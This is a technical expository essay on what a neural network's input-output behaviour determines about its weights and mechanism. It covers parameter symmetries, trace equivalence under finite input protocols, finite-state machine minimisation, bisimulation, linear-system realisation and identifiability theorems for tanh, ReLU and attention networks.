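# Explaining neural networks by their input-output behaviour, independently of how they are parameterised

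## Networks, weights and what a fixed set of inputs can show

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights and biases. It takes an input, such as an image or text encoded as numbers, and computes an output in a series of simple steps. A parameterisation is one particular setting of all the weights and biases. Training automatically searches for a setting that produces outputs suited to some task. Nobody picks the individual values, so a trained network comes with no explanation of how it gets from input to output.

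Many different settings of a network's weights compute exactly the same function. An explanation based on the weights or on single units may therefore describe something particular to one setting. An alternative is to define explanations in terms of behaviour, meaning the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs. Whether that is enough depends on when two mechanisms with the same outputs on those inputs count as the same mechanism.

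The simplest networks consist of layers of neurons. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, adds its bias, and passes the result through a fixed activation function. The most common choice below is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: relu(z) = max(0, z). Neurons between the input and the output are called hidden neurons, and their values do not appear directly in the output.

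Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network from these internal parts. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare it to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, count work as mechanistic only if it deals with the model's internals and supports causal claims by intervening on them. They contrast this with behavioural interpretability, which treats the model as a black box and studies input-output pairs on a finite test set.

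### Changes to the weights that leave the function alone

Shen (2023), in *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence*, calls two networks functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every possible input. Equivalent networks can have different architectures. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) gives an example of two equivalent ReLU networks, one with two hidden layers and the other with one.

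A function-preserving reparameterisation is a change of weights that leaves the network's function unchanged. Parameter symmetries are the changes that the architecture guarantees will preserve the function, whatever the values of the weights. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) defines them using groups, which are collections of transformations that can be chained together and undone. A group acts as a symmetry if f(T(θ), x) = f(θ, x) for every transformation T in it, every setting θ of the weights and every input x.

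The most basic symmetry swaps two neurons in the same hidden layer, along with their biases and all their incoming and outgoing weights. The next layer adds up the same contributions in a different order. A layer of d distinct neurons has d! orderings, so ten neurons give 3,628,800 settings for one function. Shen removes this redundancy by listing the neurons in order of descending bias. The remaining settings still cover every function the network can compute but fill only 1/d! of the original volume of parameter space.

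ReLU networks also allow rescaling. For any positive c, relu(cz) = c·relu(z), so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c changes the neuron's value but not its effect on the output. Rescaling gives a continuum of equivalent settings, while swapping neurons gives only finitely many. The symmetries depend on the activation function. Networks with the tanh activation, an S-shaped curve through the origin, do not allow rescaling, but they do allow flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights together. Swaps work for any activation, provided the neurons in the layer share it.

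Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have larger families of symmetries. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. Every layer takes its input from this vector through one matrix and adds its result back through another. The running total is called the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that rotating the whole stream leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, provided every matrix that takes from the stream or adds to it is rotated to match. Transformers also normalise the size of the vector between steps. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, restates a theorem showing that the symmetry is exact under RMSNorm, a common form of this normalisation, because normalising and rotating give the same result in either order.

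Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, checked this on a trained model by multiplying all the relevant matrices by a random rotation. The test loss, about 3.02 before the rotation, changed by much less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds. The symmetry gives no reason to expect some coordinates to stand out, but in a typical layer of their baseline model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates took on extreme values. These extreme values disappeared when they viewed the same stream in a randomly rotated basis. They provisionally suspect that the cause is Adam, a standard training algorithm that scales its updates coordinate by coordinate. If they are right, the outliers are a real effect of how the model was trained, but a rotated copy of the model computes the same function with the extreme values spread over many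 coordinates.

Attention heads, which move information from one token to another, can also be parameterised in more than one way. The query and key matrices, Q and K, determine how much each token draws on every other token. The value matrix V and the output matrix O determine what the head copies and how it enters the residual stream. In the 2021 framework, the head's effect depends only on the products QᵀK and OV, and different matrices can give the same product. For any invertible matrix M, replacing V with MV and O with OM⁻¹ leaves the second product unchanged, since OM⁻¹MV = OV. The vector inside the head changes from v to Mv, which can point in any direction, while every output stays the same.

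Q and K have the same freedom, although rotary position embeddings, a common way of encoding word order, narrow it. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, count over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a transformer with 110 million parameters. This matches the total for a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, each 64 numbers wide. Each head has 64² free entries in M and another 64² for Q and K, which gives 12 × 12 × 8,192 = 1,179,648. In their experiments on GPT-2 models, transformations allowed by the theory preserved the outputs to machine precision, while others produced large errors.

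How much these symmetries undermine an explanation depends on which part of the network it refers to. Swaps and rescalings relabel and resize hidden neurons but leave each one recognisable, so a claim that some neuron is active exactly when the input shows a face remains true. Rotations can make such a claim false. *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), a notebook page by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, observes that unit 37 of a network might represent Nonna Anna's face while completely equivalent networks have no single unit that does, so whether one unit represents the face is a matter of luck in training. This argument assumes that networks have something like a freedom to rotate. The residual stream and the inside of an attention head have this freedom, but hidden ReLU layers do not have it as a general symmetry.

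Measurements on the weights can also change when the network's outputs do not. Engineers often rank attention heads by the size of their gradients, which show how fast the training loss changes as a weight changes, and then remove the lowest-ranked heads. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, multiplied the queries of each head by some factor and divided its keys by the same factor. This doesn't change any output, but it shrinks one gradient and enlarges the other. Across 66 tests on text classifiers, the top three heads before and after the change had a median of one head in common. In the largest of the pruning tests, two weight settings of one model made identical predictions before pruning. When the 22 lowest-ranked heads in each were removed, one scored 50.92% and the other 94.84%.

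### Two ways to compute a maximum

Swaps and rescalings do not account for all the ways in which ReLU networks can agree, and a very small network is enough to show it. It takes two numbers, a and b, and returns the larger. *On the algorithmic construction of deep ReLU networks* (2025) gives a construction with one hidden neuron and a pass-through connection, which carries an input straight to the output. One version is

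f(a, b) = a + relu(b − a),

and exchanging the roles of the two inputs gives

g(a, b) = b + relu(a − b).

The networks f(a, b) = a + relu(b − a) and g(a, b) = b + relu(a − b) both compute max(a, b). The neuron in f gives the amount by which b exceeds a, and f adds that amount to a. In g, the roles of a and b are swapped. On the input (2, 5), the neuron in f has the value 3 and the output is 2 + 3 = 5, while the neuron in g has the value relu(−3) = 0 and the output is 5 + 0 = 5. A third network, h(a, b) = a + ½relu(2(b − a)), is f with its neuron rescaled by a factor of 2. On (2, 5), its neuron has the value 6 and its output is again 5.

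No swap or positive rescaling turns f into g. Each network has only one hidden neuron, so there is nothing to swap. The neuron's incoming weights for a and b are (−1, 1) in f and (1, −1) in g, and multiplying by a positive factor can't turn the first pair into the second. Rescaling also doesn't change the pass-through connection, which carries a in one network and b in the other.

The identity relu(z) = z + relu(−z) does turn f into g. With z = b − a, it gives a + relu(b − a) = a + (b − a) + relu(a − b) = b + relu(a − b). Reversing the neuron leaves the linear term b − a, which the pass-through connection absorbs. *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification* (2026) likewise describes the orientation of a hidden neuron as "not intrinsic" in networks with one input and a free pass-through connection. The reversal requires adjustable pass-through weights. If the architecture permanently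 connects a to the output, g does not belong to that architecture, and f and g are equivalent networks with different architectures.

The example also works without the pass-through connection. Since a = relu(a) − relu(−a), two extra neurons can replace it. Then f becomes relu(a) − relu(−a) + relu(b − a), and g becomes relu(b) − relu(−b) + relu(a − b), which are ordinary networks with three hidden neurons each. No neuron in f has incoming weights that are a positive multiple of those of a neuron in g, so no combination of swaps and rescalings turns one network into the other. Zhao and colleagues use the term hidden symmetries for equivalences that swaps and rescalings don't account for, and a body of theorems gives conditions under which ReLU networks have none.

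A fourth network, m(a, b) = b − relu(b − a), computes the smaller of the two numbers. Its hidden neuron has the same value as f's on every input. So f shares its hidden neuron with m, which computes a different function, but not with g, which computes the same function as f.

### Protocols and traces

Functional equivalence refers to every possible input, and nobody can test every possible input. What an investigator has is a list of inputs and a record. The research on this has no common vocabulary, so two plain words will do. A protocol P is a list of inputs x₁, …, xₙ together with a rule r for what to write down when a network N runs on each of them. The trace of N under P is the full record:

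T_P(N) = (r(N, x₁), …, r(N, xₙ)).

Two networks N and N′ are trace equivalent under P if T_P(N) = T_P(N′). In the simplest case, r records only the output.

A protocol may also choose each input based on the responses so far. The definition still works as long as the rule for choosing is deterministic. Two networks with the same responses up to some point then receive the same next input, and the first response that differs makes their traces differ.

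Several recent works contain similar ideas. *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space* (2026) calls two settings of the weights behaviourally equivalent if a given map from settings to behaviours assigns them the same behaviour. Trace equivalence is the case where the behaviour is a trace. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) groups settings that make the same predictions on a chosen set of data points, but only if a smooth path connects them along which those predictions stay the same.

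If the pass-through weights of f and g are adjustable, whether the two networks meet the extra demand depends on the data. If the data consist of (2, 5) alone, one can fade out the neuron in f while the pass-through connection makes up for its contribution, reverse the silent neuron's weights, shift the pass-through connection from a to b, and switch the neuron back on, keeping the output at 5 throughout. If the data include every pair of numbers, no such path exists. The function has a crease along the line a = b that only the neuron produces, and reversing the neuron's weights means passing through a point where the crease is gone. Trace equivalence requires only equal records, so it groups f and g together in both cases.

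Trace equivalence is an equivalence relation because it is defined by equality of traces. Every protocol therefore sorts all networks into classes that do not overlap. Approximate agreement does not produce such classes, because it is not transitive. If outputs within 0.1 of each other count as the same, then 5.00 matches 5.08 and 5.08 matches 5.16, but 5.00 does not match 5.16.

Now let P′ contain all the inputs of P and some more, with the same rule for recording. Networks that agree on P′ also agree on P, so every class under P′ lies inside a class under P. Adding inputs can therefore split classes but never merge them.

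| Input (a, b) | Output of f, g and h | Output of m | Neuron in f and m | Neuron in h | Neuron in g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 5) | 5 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| (5, 2) | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Under the protocol with inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), the maximum, the minimum, the average of a and b, the function that returns a, and the function that returns b all have the same trace, (0, 1). Adding more inputs with two equal numbers, such as (3, 3), would not separate any of them. Adding (2, 5) separates some of them, since the maximum gives 5, the minimum 2 and the average 3.5. The function that returns b also gives 5, so separating it from the maximum requires another input, such as (5, 2).

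Adding more inputs never rules out every alternative. A network that computes max(a, b) + relu(a − 100) matches the maximum on all four inputs but differs from it once a exceeds 100, and a similar term can be constructed for any other finite list. Inferring functional equivalence from a finite trace therefore requires an assumption about which networks are possible. A single input constrains the weights very little. Zhao and colleagues consider a network with one hidden layer whose values are never all zero. For any one input, one can apply any invertible matrix to the first layer's weights and then adjust the second layer so that the output on that input does not change.

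The rule for recording matters as much as the list of inputs. Language models turn raw scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which gives the same result if a constant is added to all the scores (Han, Wang and colleagues, *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, 2026). A protocol that records probabilities therefore cannot distinguish some models that a protocol recording raw scores would separate. A rule can also record values inside the network. If it records the hidden neuron's value on (2, 5), it separates f, g and h, with values of 3, 0 and 6, although f and h differ only in the units of one neuron. If it instead records the output and whether the neuron is active, it still separates g from the other two but no longer distinguishes f from h.

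When only outputs are observed, f, g and h are trace equivalent under every protocol, however long. Opinions differ on what this implies for explaining them. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, hold that if a function-preserving reparameterisation changes a quantity computed from a network's internals, that quantity belongs to the parameterisation and not to the model. By this rule, the difference between 3 and 6 clearly belongs to the parameterisation. Read broadly, the rule also covers the difference between f and g, at least where the pass-through weights are adjustable.

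Barez and colleagues argue, in contrast, that two models with identical input-output behaviour may carry out radically different computations, one resting on robust features and the other on brittle shortcuts. But a shortcut that breaks in new circumstances produces different outputs there, so some longer protocol would expose it, even if nobody knows in advance which input to add. No added input, however, would distinguish f from g. We can describe f as starting with a and adding any amount by which b exceeds a, and g as starting with b and adding any amount by which a exceeds b. Each description is accurate for its own network and false of the other. We still have to decide whether these are two explanations or one, and so whether an explanation should depend on anything beyond the trace.

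## Theorems on what behaviour determines about a mechanism

The networks f and g show that behaviour does not always determine a mechanism. For several kinds of system, however, mathematicians have proved that the complete input-output behaviour determines the internal workings, either uniquely or up to a stated set of changes that do not affect behaviour. This property is called identifiability. The theorems differ in the changes they allow and in what they assume, and the oldest concern machines far simpler than neural networks.

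### Finite-state machines

A finite-state machine is always in one of finitely many states. It reads a string of symbols one at a time, and the current state and the symbol together determine the next state. In the version Edward Moore studied in 1956, the machine also produces an output that depends only on its current state. Moore asked what an experimenter could learn about the machine only by choosing its inputs and watching its outputs.

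He showed that a single copy of a machine may not be enough to find out which state it started in. The following machine is an example.

| State | Output | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | D | C |
| B | 0 | A | C |
| C | 0 | D | D |
| D | 1 | B | B |

For any two of these states, some input separates them. For example, the symbol 0 separates A from B because A moves to D and B moves to A, and D and A have different outputs. But an experimenter who begins with 0 can no longer separate A from C, since both have moved to D, and one who begins with 1 can no longer separate A from B. An experimenter who can return the machine to its starting state avoids this problem by trying again. This is always possible with feedforward networks, in which information passes once from input to output, because every run starts afresh.

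Moore also proved that no finite experiment can distinguish a machine from all other possible machines. For any experiment, one can build a second machine that counts the symbols it has read, behaves like the original until the experiment ends, and then behaves differently. The network that computes max(a, b) + relu(a − 100) similarly matches max(a, b) until a exceeds 100.

In 1957, John Myhill and Anil Nerode found a way to define a machine's states from its behaviour alone. Call the string that a machine has read so far its history. Two histories u and v are equivalent if, for every continuation w, the output after uw equals the output after vw. Each class of equivalent histories serves as one state. Reading a symbol s moves the machine from the class of u to the class of us. Any history in the class gives the same result, because equivalent histories remain equivalent after the same symbol.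 A finite machine can produce the behaviour if and only if there are finitely many classes. The number of classes is the number of states in the smallest such machine, and any two smallest machines are identical except for the names of their states.

A machine can report whether its input contains an even or odd number of 1s by counting them modulo 4. Its states are 0, 1, 2 and 3. Reading a 1 moves it to the next state, or from 3 back to 0, and reading a 0 leaves its state unchanged. It outputs "even" in states 0 and 2 and "odd" in states 1 and 3. The empty history puts the machine in state 0 and the history 11 puts it in state 2, but from either state, its output after any continuation w is the parity of the number of 1s in w. States 0 and 2 therefore merge, and so do 1 and 3, which leaves a two-state machine that changes state on every 1.

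Anyone who opens the four-state machine can see it counting to four, but no input-output trace contains evidence of the count. This depends on what the machine outputs. If it showed a light only in state 0, all four states would have different future outputs, so none would merge. Whether the two-state switch is the machine's real mechanism is a philosophical question for a later section.

A simple procedure finds the smallest machine. It groups the states by output, splits any group whose members move to different groups on the same symbol, and repeats until nothing splits. With the parity output, the groups {0, 2} and {1, 3} never split. With the light, the groups start as {0} and {1, 2, 3}. State 3 splits off because a 1 takes it to state 0, and then state 2 splits off because a 1 takes it to state 3. *When Is Forgetting Provenance Lawful?* (Carr, 2026) shows for a broader class of systems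 that the number of rounds is at most the number of states minus the number of initial groups. Here that limit is 4 − 2 = 2, and the machine with the light takes both rounds.

This bound means that a finite experiment can settle whether two machines with at most n states each behave identically. To see why, run the procedure on all 2n states together. Unless every output is the same, there are at least two groups at the start, so the procedure ends within 2n − 2 rounds. Two machines that agree on all strings of up to 2n − 2 symbols therefore agree on all strings. For machines with four states and two input symbols, that is 127 strings, including the empty one. Moore's rival machine can match the results of a finite experiment and still behave differently on other strings only because it has more states than the bound allows. Methods for learning a machine efficiently from queries, without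 listing every string, are covered with the experiments that use only inputs and outputs.

### Machines that can branch

In the systems discussed so far, the state and the symbol determine the next state. In a nondeterministic system, they may allow several. *Operational methods in semantics* (Amadio, 2025) gives the example of programs whose processes compete for the same resources, so that one input can lead to different states. For such systems, comparing records and comparing mechanisms can give different results.

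The standard example is a pair of vending machines. Machine V takes a coin and then lets the customer choose tea or coffee. Machine W takes a coin and then moves unpredictably to a state that offers only tea or to one that offers only coffee. Both can perform exactly the same sequences of actions: nothing, a coin, a coin and then tea, or a coin and then coffee. In the theory of concurrent systems, each such sequence is called a "trace", and two systems with the same set of traces are trace equivalent. V and W are therefore trace equivalent, but only V guarantees that a customer who wants tea can get it.

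Bisimulation is a stricter comparison. In Carr's formulation, a relation between states is a strong bisimulation if, whenever s and t are related and s can move to s′ by some action, t can move by the same action to some t′ related to s′, and the same holds with the roles exchanged. No strong bisimulation relates V and W. If W takes the coin and moves to its tea-only state, V can match only by moving to its single state after the coin. From there V can serve coffee, which W's tea-only state cannot match.

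Bisimilar systems always have the same traces, because each can match any sequence of the other's actions step by step. For deterministic systems the converse also holds. Suppose s and t have the same traces and s moves to s′ by action a. Then t can also move by a to some t′, and determinism makes this its only such move. The traces of s′ are whatever can follow a in the traces of s, and likewise for t′ and t, so s′ and t′ have the same traces. Having the same traces is therefore a bisimulation. This explains a similarity between two algorithms. *Standard Automata Theory and Process Algebra* (2022) quotes Davide Sangiorgi's observation that the 1950s algorithm for minimising deterministic machines closely resembles a later one that refines groups of states step by step. The later algorithm is the standard way to compute bisimulations.

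A neural network with fixed weights is deterministic, so the distinction between V and W does not arise for the network as a whole. It can arise, however, when only part of the network's state is recorded. Nappa (2026), in *Endogenous Interpretation*, a working paper about recovering the logic of disguised programs, points out that hiding part of a deterministic system's state can make the visible part look nondeterministic, because one visible state then corresponds to several actual ones.

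Someone explaining a deterministic machine may still allow nondeterministic candidates when looking for the smallest system with the same traces. As Nappa explains, the smallest system may then be exponentially smaller than the smallest deterministic one, but it is generally not unique. Deciding whether such a system with at most k states exists is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory. The smallest machine is therefore canonical only relative to a class of permitted machines, and whoever gives the explanation has to choose that class.

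### Linear systems and changes of coordinates

A linear system has a list of numbers as its state. At each time step t it receives an input u, updates its state x and produces an output y:

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ and yₜ = Cxₜ,

where A, B and C are fixed matrices. If the system starts from zero, a single unit input produces the outputs CB, CAB, CA²B and so on, and this sequence determines the response to every other input. A realisation of a given behaviour is any choice of A, B and C that produces it, and a minimal realisation is one with the shortest possible state.

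Rudolf Kalman showed in the early 1960s that a realisation is minimal exactly when inputs can drive the state to any value and later outputs can distinguish any two states. He also showed that any two minimal realisations of the same behaviour differ only by a change of coordinates, given by an invertible matrix T with A′ = TAT⁻¹, B′ = TB and C′ = CT⁻¹.

This leaves more freedom than renaming states does. Take a system that stores two fading memories of its input, p and q. At each step p shrinks to 0.9 of its value and q to 0.5, the new input is added to both, and the output is p + q. Now describe the same system by the sum s = p + q and the difference d = p − q. The updates become

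s′ = 0.7s + 0.2d + 2u and d′ = 0.2s + 0.7d,

and the output is s. The original description has two independent memories, while the new one has two quantities that constantly affect each other. Both are minimal, and behaviour gives no reason to prefer either. But every minimal realisation has a matrix A with the eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5, so the two rates of fading are a fact about the behaviour itself.

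A finite record is again enough if the systems' size is bounded. If two systems each have a state of at most n numbers and their first 2n responses to a unit input agree, then all their later responses agree too, by the Cayley–Hamilton theorem of linear algebra.

### Neurons in feedforward networks

Feedforward networks have no state that persists over time, and the corresponding theorems concern their weights. Héctor Sussmann proved the basic result in 1992 for networks with one hidden layer of tanh neurons. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) restates it for networks that take a single number x and compute

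f(x) = d + a₁ tanh(b₁x + c₁) + … + aₕ tanh(bₕx + cₕ).

Such a network is reducible if it has one of four kinds of redundancy. A neuron may have an outgoing weight aᵢ of zero, so that it has no effect, or an incoming weight bᵢ of zero, so that it only adds a constant. Two neurons may have the same incoming weight and bias, or exactly opposite ones, so that a single neuron could replace both. Sussmann showed that an irreducible network is minimal, meaning that no network of this kind with fewer hidden neurons computes the same function. He also showed that two irreducible networks compute the same function only if swaps and sign flips turn one into the other. For an irreducible network with ten hidden neurons, 10! × 2¹⁰ = 3,715,891,200 parameter settings therefore compute the same function, each isolated from the rest.

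This changes when a network has redundant neurons. If two neurons both compute tanh(x) and the output needs 2 tanh(x), their outgoing weights can be 1 and 1, 5 and −3, or any other pair that sums to 2. If the outgoing weights sum to zero, the two neurons can share any incoming weight and bias, because their contributions always cancel. An investigator could then find a clear pattern in what activates these neurons and still learn nothing about how the network produces its output.

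A redundant neuron also connects parameter settings that would otherwise be isolated. To show this, Farrugia-Roberts reduces the redundant neuron to a blank one, with all its weights at zero. One can gradually give the blank neuron the incoming weight and bias of another neuron i, which has no effect while the blank neuron's outgoing weight is zero. One can then move i's outgoing weight across and blank i, still without changing the function. With a blank neuron as temporary storage, any two neurons can change places, so all settings that compute the function form one connected set. If at least half of the neurons are superfluous, a path of at most seven straight segments connects any two settings.

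A network with weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution is reducible with probability zero. Farrugia-Roberts argues that reducible networks still matter, because trained weights are not drawn at random and training may favour simple solutions with redundant neurons.

In 1994, Charles Fefferman extended the uniqueness result to tanh networks with any number of layers. Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2023), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, summarise his theorem as follows. If two networks compute the same function and meet a few generic conditions, which exclude only exceptional weights, they have the same architecture, including the number of layers, and the same weights up to swaps and sign flips.

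A ReLU network's function determines less about the network. The earlier pair of equivalent networks, with one and two hidden layers, shows that the function need not determine the depth. The function consists of flat pieces that meet at creases. In a network with one hidden layer, a neuron with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weight a produces a crease where w·x + b = 0, and the slope of the output changes by aw across the crease.

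If no two neurons share a crease, we can read every crease and every change of slope from the function. These determine each neuron except for its scaling and the side of the crease on which it is active. Reversing a neuron, as in the step from f to g, changes the function by a linear term with slope aw. Without a pass-through connection to absorb that term, reversing several neurons can leave the function unchanged only if their vectors aw add up to zero. For randomly drawn weights this has probability zero, so almost all such networks are unique up to swaps and rescalings.

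The three-neuron networks for the maximum are among the exceptions. In relu(a) − relu(−a) + relu(b − a), the first two neurons share the crease a = 0 and cancel each other's change of slope, so the function has no crease there. These networks are still minimal. The maximum has a single crease, at a = b. A network with this crease and only two hidden neurons either has an output that depends only on a − b or has another visible crease, and neither is true of the maximum. Minimality therefore guarantees uniqueness for tanh networks with one hidden layer but not for ReLU networks, even when they compute a function as ordinary as the maximum.

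For deeper ReLU networks, the known theorems need further conditions, several of which Bona-Pellissier and colleagues describe. Phuong and Lampert considered architectures in which no layer is wider than the one before. They showed that, for any open region of inputs, there is a network of this kind whose function on that region determines its weights, up to swaps and rescalings, among all generic alternatives. Rolnick and Kording showed that the complete function determines both the architecture and the weights if the boundary at which each neuron switches on crosses the boundaries of all neurons in the neighbouring layers.

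Bona-Pellissier and colleagues consider two networks that have the same known architecture and agree on a set of inputs Ω. If a condition they call P holds, the networks' weights must be the same up to swaps and rescalings, so the networks agree on every input. The researchers see this as support for interpreting individual layers, since such an interpretation means more if the function has essentially one parameterisation.

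All these results assume exact agreement, and approximate agreement can be much less informative. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues cite a construction that works for any commonly used activation function, provided the first hidden layer has at least three neurons. It gives a sequence of networks whose functions approach zero, while any weights that produce those functions grow without limit. Networks can therefore have close outputs on all inputs without having close weights, even after allowing for symmetries.

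### Attention and the final layer

The symmetries of attention heads in the previous section are parameter changes that leave the function the same. The corresponding theorems show that there are no others. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates such a theorem for a single attention layer with several heads. Suppose two layers compute the same function, all their matrices have full rank, and no two heads within a layer have the same product of query and key matrices. Then the layers have the same number of heads, and reordering the heads and applying two invertible matrices within each head, one for queries and keys and one for values and outputs, turns one layer into the other.

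The requirement that the products differ excludes redundancy, as Sussmann's conditions do. Two heads with the same query-key product attend to the same tokens in the same proportions. Only the sum of what they copy affects the output, so one can often split that sum between them in many ways.

Rotary position embeddings reduce this freedom, and Tran and colleagues determine exactly what is left. The coordinates of queries and keys come in pairs, and the only changes that preserve the head's behaviour are rotating and rescaling each pair. For a head that is 64 numbers wide, this reduces the freedom in the query and key matrices from 4,096 dimensions to 64. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) determines the freedom in grouped-query attention, where several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. All heads in a group must therefore use the same two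 invertible matrices.

These results concern one layer at a time. In January 2026, *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) described the identifiability of deep non-linear attention networks as an open problem. Konda (2026) solved an important case in October, in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*. The theorem applies to stacks of single-head attention layers with no residual stream and no other kinds of layer. It covers softmax and many similar ways of turning scores into weights.

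The function of such a network cannot determine every matrix separately, so Konda asks whether it determines certain combinations of them: a matrix L that combines the value matrices of all layers, and a score matrix M for each layer, written in the coordinates of the original input. With softmax, the function determines L and every M exactly if L is not zero and no M is antisymmetric (equal to minus its transpose). Only exceptional weights violate these conditions.

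The proof uses inputs whose tokens are nearly identical. If all tokens equal the same vector m, each layer changes them only through its value matrix, and the output is Lm, which determines L. Now take two tokens, m + εz and m − εz, where ε is small. To leading order, the first layer shifts their average by ε²z(mᵀMz), which depends on its score matrix M. It also pulls the tokens together, to a distance proportional to ε³, so the second layer shifts the average only at order (ε³)² = ε⁶. The third layer's effect first appears at order ε¹⁸ and the fourth's at ε⁵⁴. Since each layer's effect first appears at a different order, one can find the first layer, subtract its effect, and go on to the next.

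In the exceptional cases, input-output behaviour may leave the score matrices of whole layers undetermined. If a layer's score matrix is zero, softmax weights all tokens equally and the layer replaces each token with the same average. All later layers then average identical vectors, so their score matrices have no effect on the output. Konda observes that, in a related case, neither more inputs nor higher precision would reveal even whether a later score matrix is zero. The theorem does not apply to ordinary transformers, because they have a residual stream that carries each token past the attention layer. The residual stream would also keep a single layer with uniform attention from erasing the differences between tokens.

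Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give a result about the last step of the computation that assumes nothing about the rest of the architecture. They consider two models that turn an input x into vectors γ(x) and γ*(x) of the same length d, then multiply these by matrices Λ and Λ* to obtain the output scores. If the scores agree on every input in some set, the vectors γ(x) for this set span all d dimensions, and both matrices have rank d, then one invertible linear map turns γ(x) into γ*(x) for every input in the set. The main step of the proof uses the fact that Λ* has a left inverse because it has rank d. Applying this inverse to both sides of Λ*γ*(x) = Λγ(x) gives γ*(x) as a linear function of γ(x).

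If the final step also adds biases, the map may include a constant shift, which makes it affine. As in Kalman's theorem, behaviour determines the linear relations between vectors but not their individual coordinates. For example, if γ(x) lies halfway between the γ vectors for two other inputs in the set, γ*(x) lies halfway between the γ* vectors for the same two inputs. Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version, in which nearly equal scores imply nearly linear alignment, with an error that depends on how well conditioned the output matrices are. The theorem does not constrain how either model computes its final vectors, and their earlier layers may have nothing in common.

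### What a finite set of inputs leaves open

Most of these theorems take the whole function as given, together with conditions that exclude exceptional cases.

| System | What complete behaviour leaves free | What the theorem assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic finite-state machine | Names of states | Smallest machine |
| Linear system | Coordinates of the state | Shortest state |
| Tanh network, one hidden layer | Order and signs of neurons | No redundant neurons |
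| Tanh network, many layers | Order and signs of neurons | Generic weights |
| ReLU network, many layers | Order and positive scale of neurons | Known architecture and conditions on the creases |
| One attention layer | Order of heads, two invertible matrices per head | Full rank, distinct query-key products |
| Stack of single-head softmax layers | Factors behind L and the score matrices | Known architecture, generic weights |
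| Final-layer vectors | An invertible linear or affine map | Equal lengths, spanning vectors, full rank |

With a finite set of inputs, two weight settings are equivalent if they have the same trace, meaning the same output on every input in the set. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani and colleagues, 2024) finds the settings equivalent to the current one by taking, for each data point, all settings that give the same output there, and then intersecting these sets. The intersection contains every setting that computes the same function as the current one, and usually many others.

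Suppose, for example, that a network with one hidden neuron computes w₁relu(w₂x + b) and that the input 1 gives the output 2. The functions that fit include relu(x + 1), 2relu(x) and relu(3 − x), and the weights that fit form a two-dimensional surface. If the input 2 gives the output 3, only relu(x + 1) still fits. The weights that fit now form a curve of rescalings that all compute this function, so no further input can narrow them down. These two inputs determine the function only because the network has a single hidden neuron. With a second one, relu(x + 1) + relu(x − 5) fits equally well.

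Large networks usually have far more weights than a protocol has recorded outputs. Roy and colleagues analyse the linearised network, which approximates the effect of small changes to the weights. Recording O outputs for each of N inputs imposes at most N × O constraints on these changes. If a network has a million weights and the protocol records ten outputs for each of a thousand inputs, there are at least 990,000 independent directions in which the weights can move without changing the trace, to a first approximation. Some of these directions are symmetries, and the others change the function on inputs outside the protocol.

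Roy and colleagues use the stricter grouping from the previous section, in which parameter settings must also be connected by a path along which the outputs stay constant. They treat each group as a single point of a quotient space. They measure the distance between two nearby settings by how much the recorded outputs differ, so the distance along such a path is zero. They wanted to explain why the Laplace approximation, a common method of estimating a network's uncertainty, often fits the data poorly. They attribute the poor fit to the method spreading probability along directions that should not matter. In a small test, adding data left fewer such directions, and the fit improved.

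Whether a finite set of measurements can reveal as much as the whole function depends on the type of network. Eduardo Sontag proved in 2002 that, for functions that depend analytically on their inputs and on r parameters, almost any choice of 2r + 1 inputs can distinguish every two parameter settings that produce different functions. Tanh networks of a fixed size meet this condition. One with three hidden neurons and a single input has ten weights and biases, so 21 inputs are enough to determine its function if the investigator can record the outputs exactly.

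ReLU networks do not meet it, because of their creases. With three hidden neurons, a ReLU network can compute relu(x − p) − 2relu(x − p − δ) + relu(x − p − 2δ), a bump that is zero everywhere except between p and p + 2δ. For any finite list of inputs, one can choose p and δ so that the bump is zero at every input on the list. Therefore, no finite protocol can distinguish the zero function from every other function this architecture can compute, even though the architecture is known.

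Results for ReLU networks that use only finitely many inputs are accordingly more limited. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues describe a result by Stock and Gribonval, who found a necessary and sufficient condition on a network's weights for there to be a finite set of inputs on which every nearby parameter setting, except rescalings, gives different outputs. The set depends on the network, and more distant settings may still give the same outputs on those inputs.

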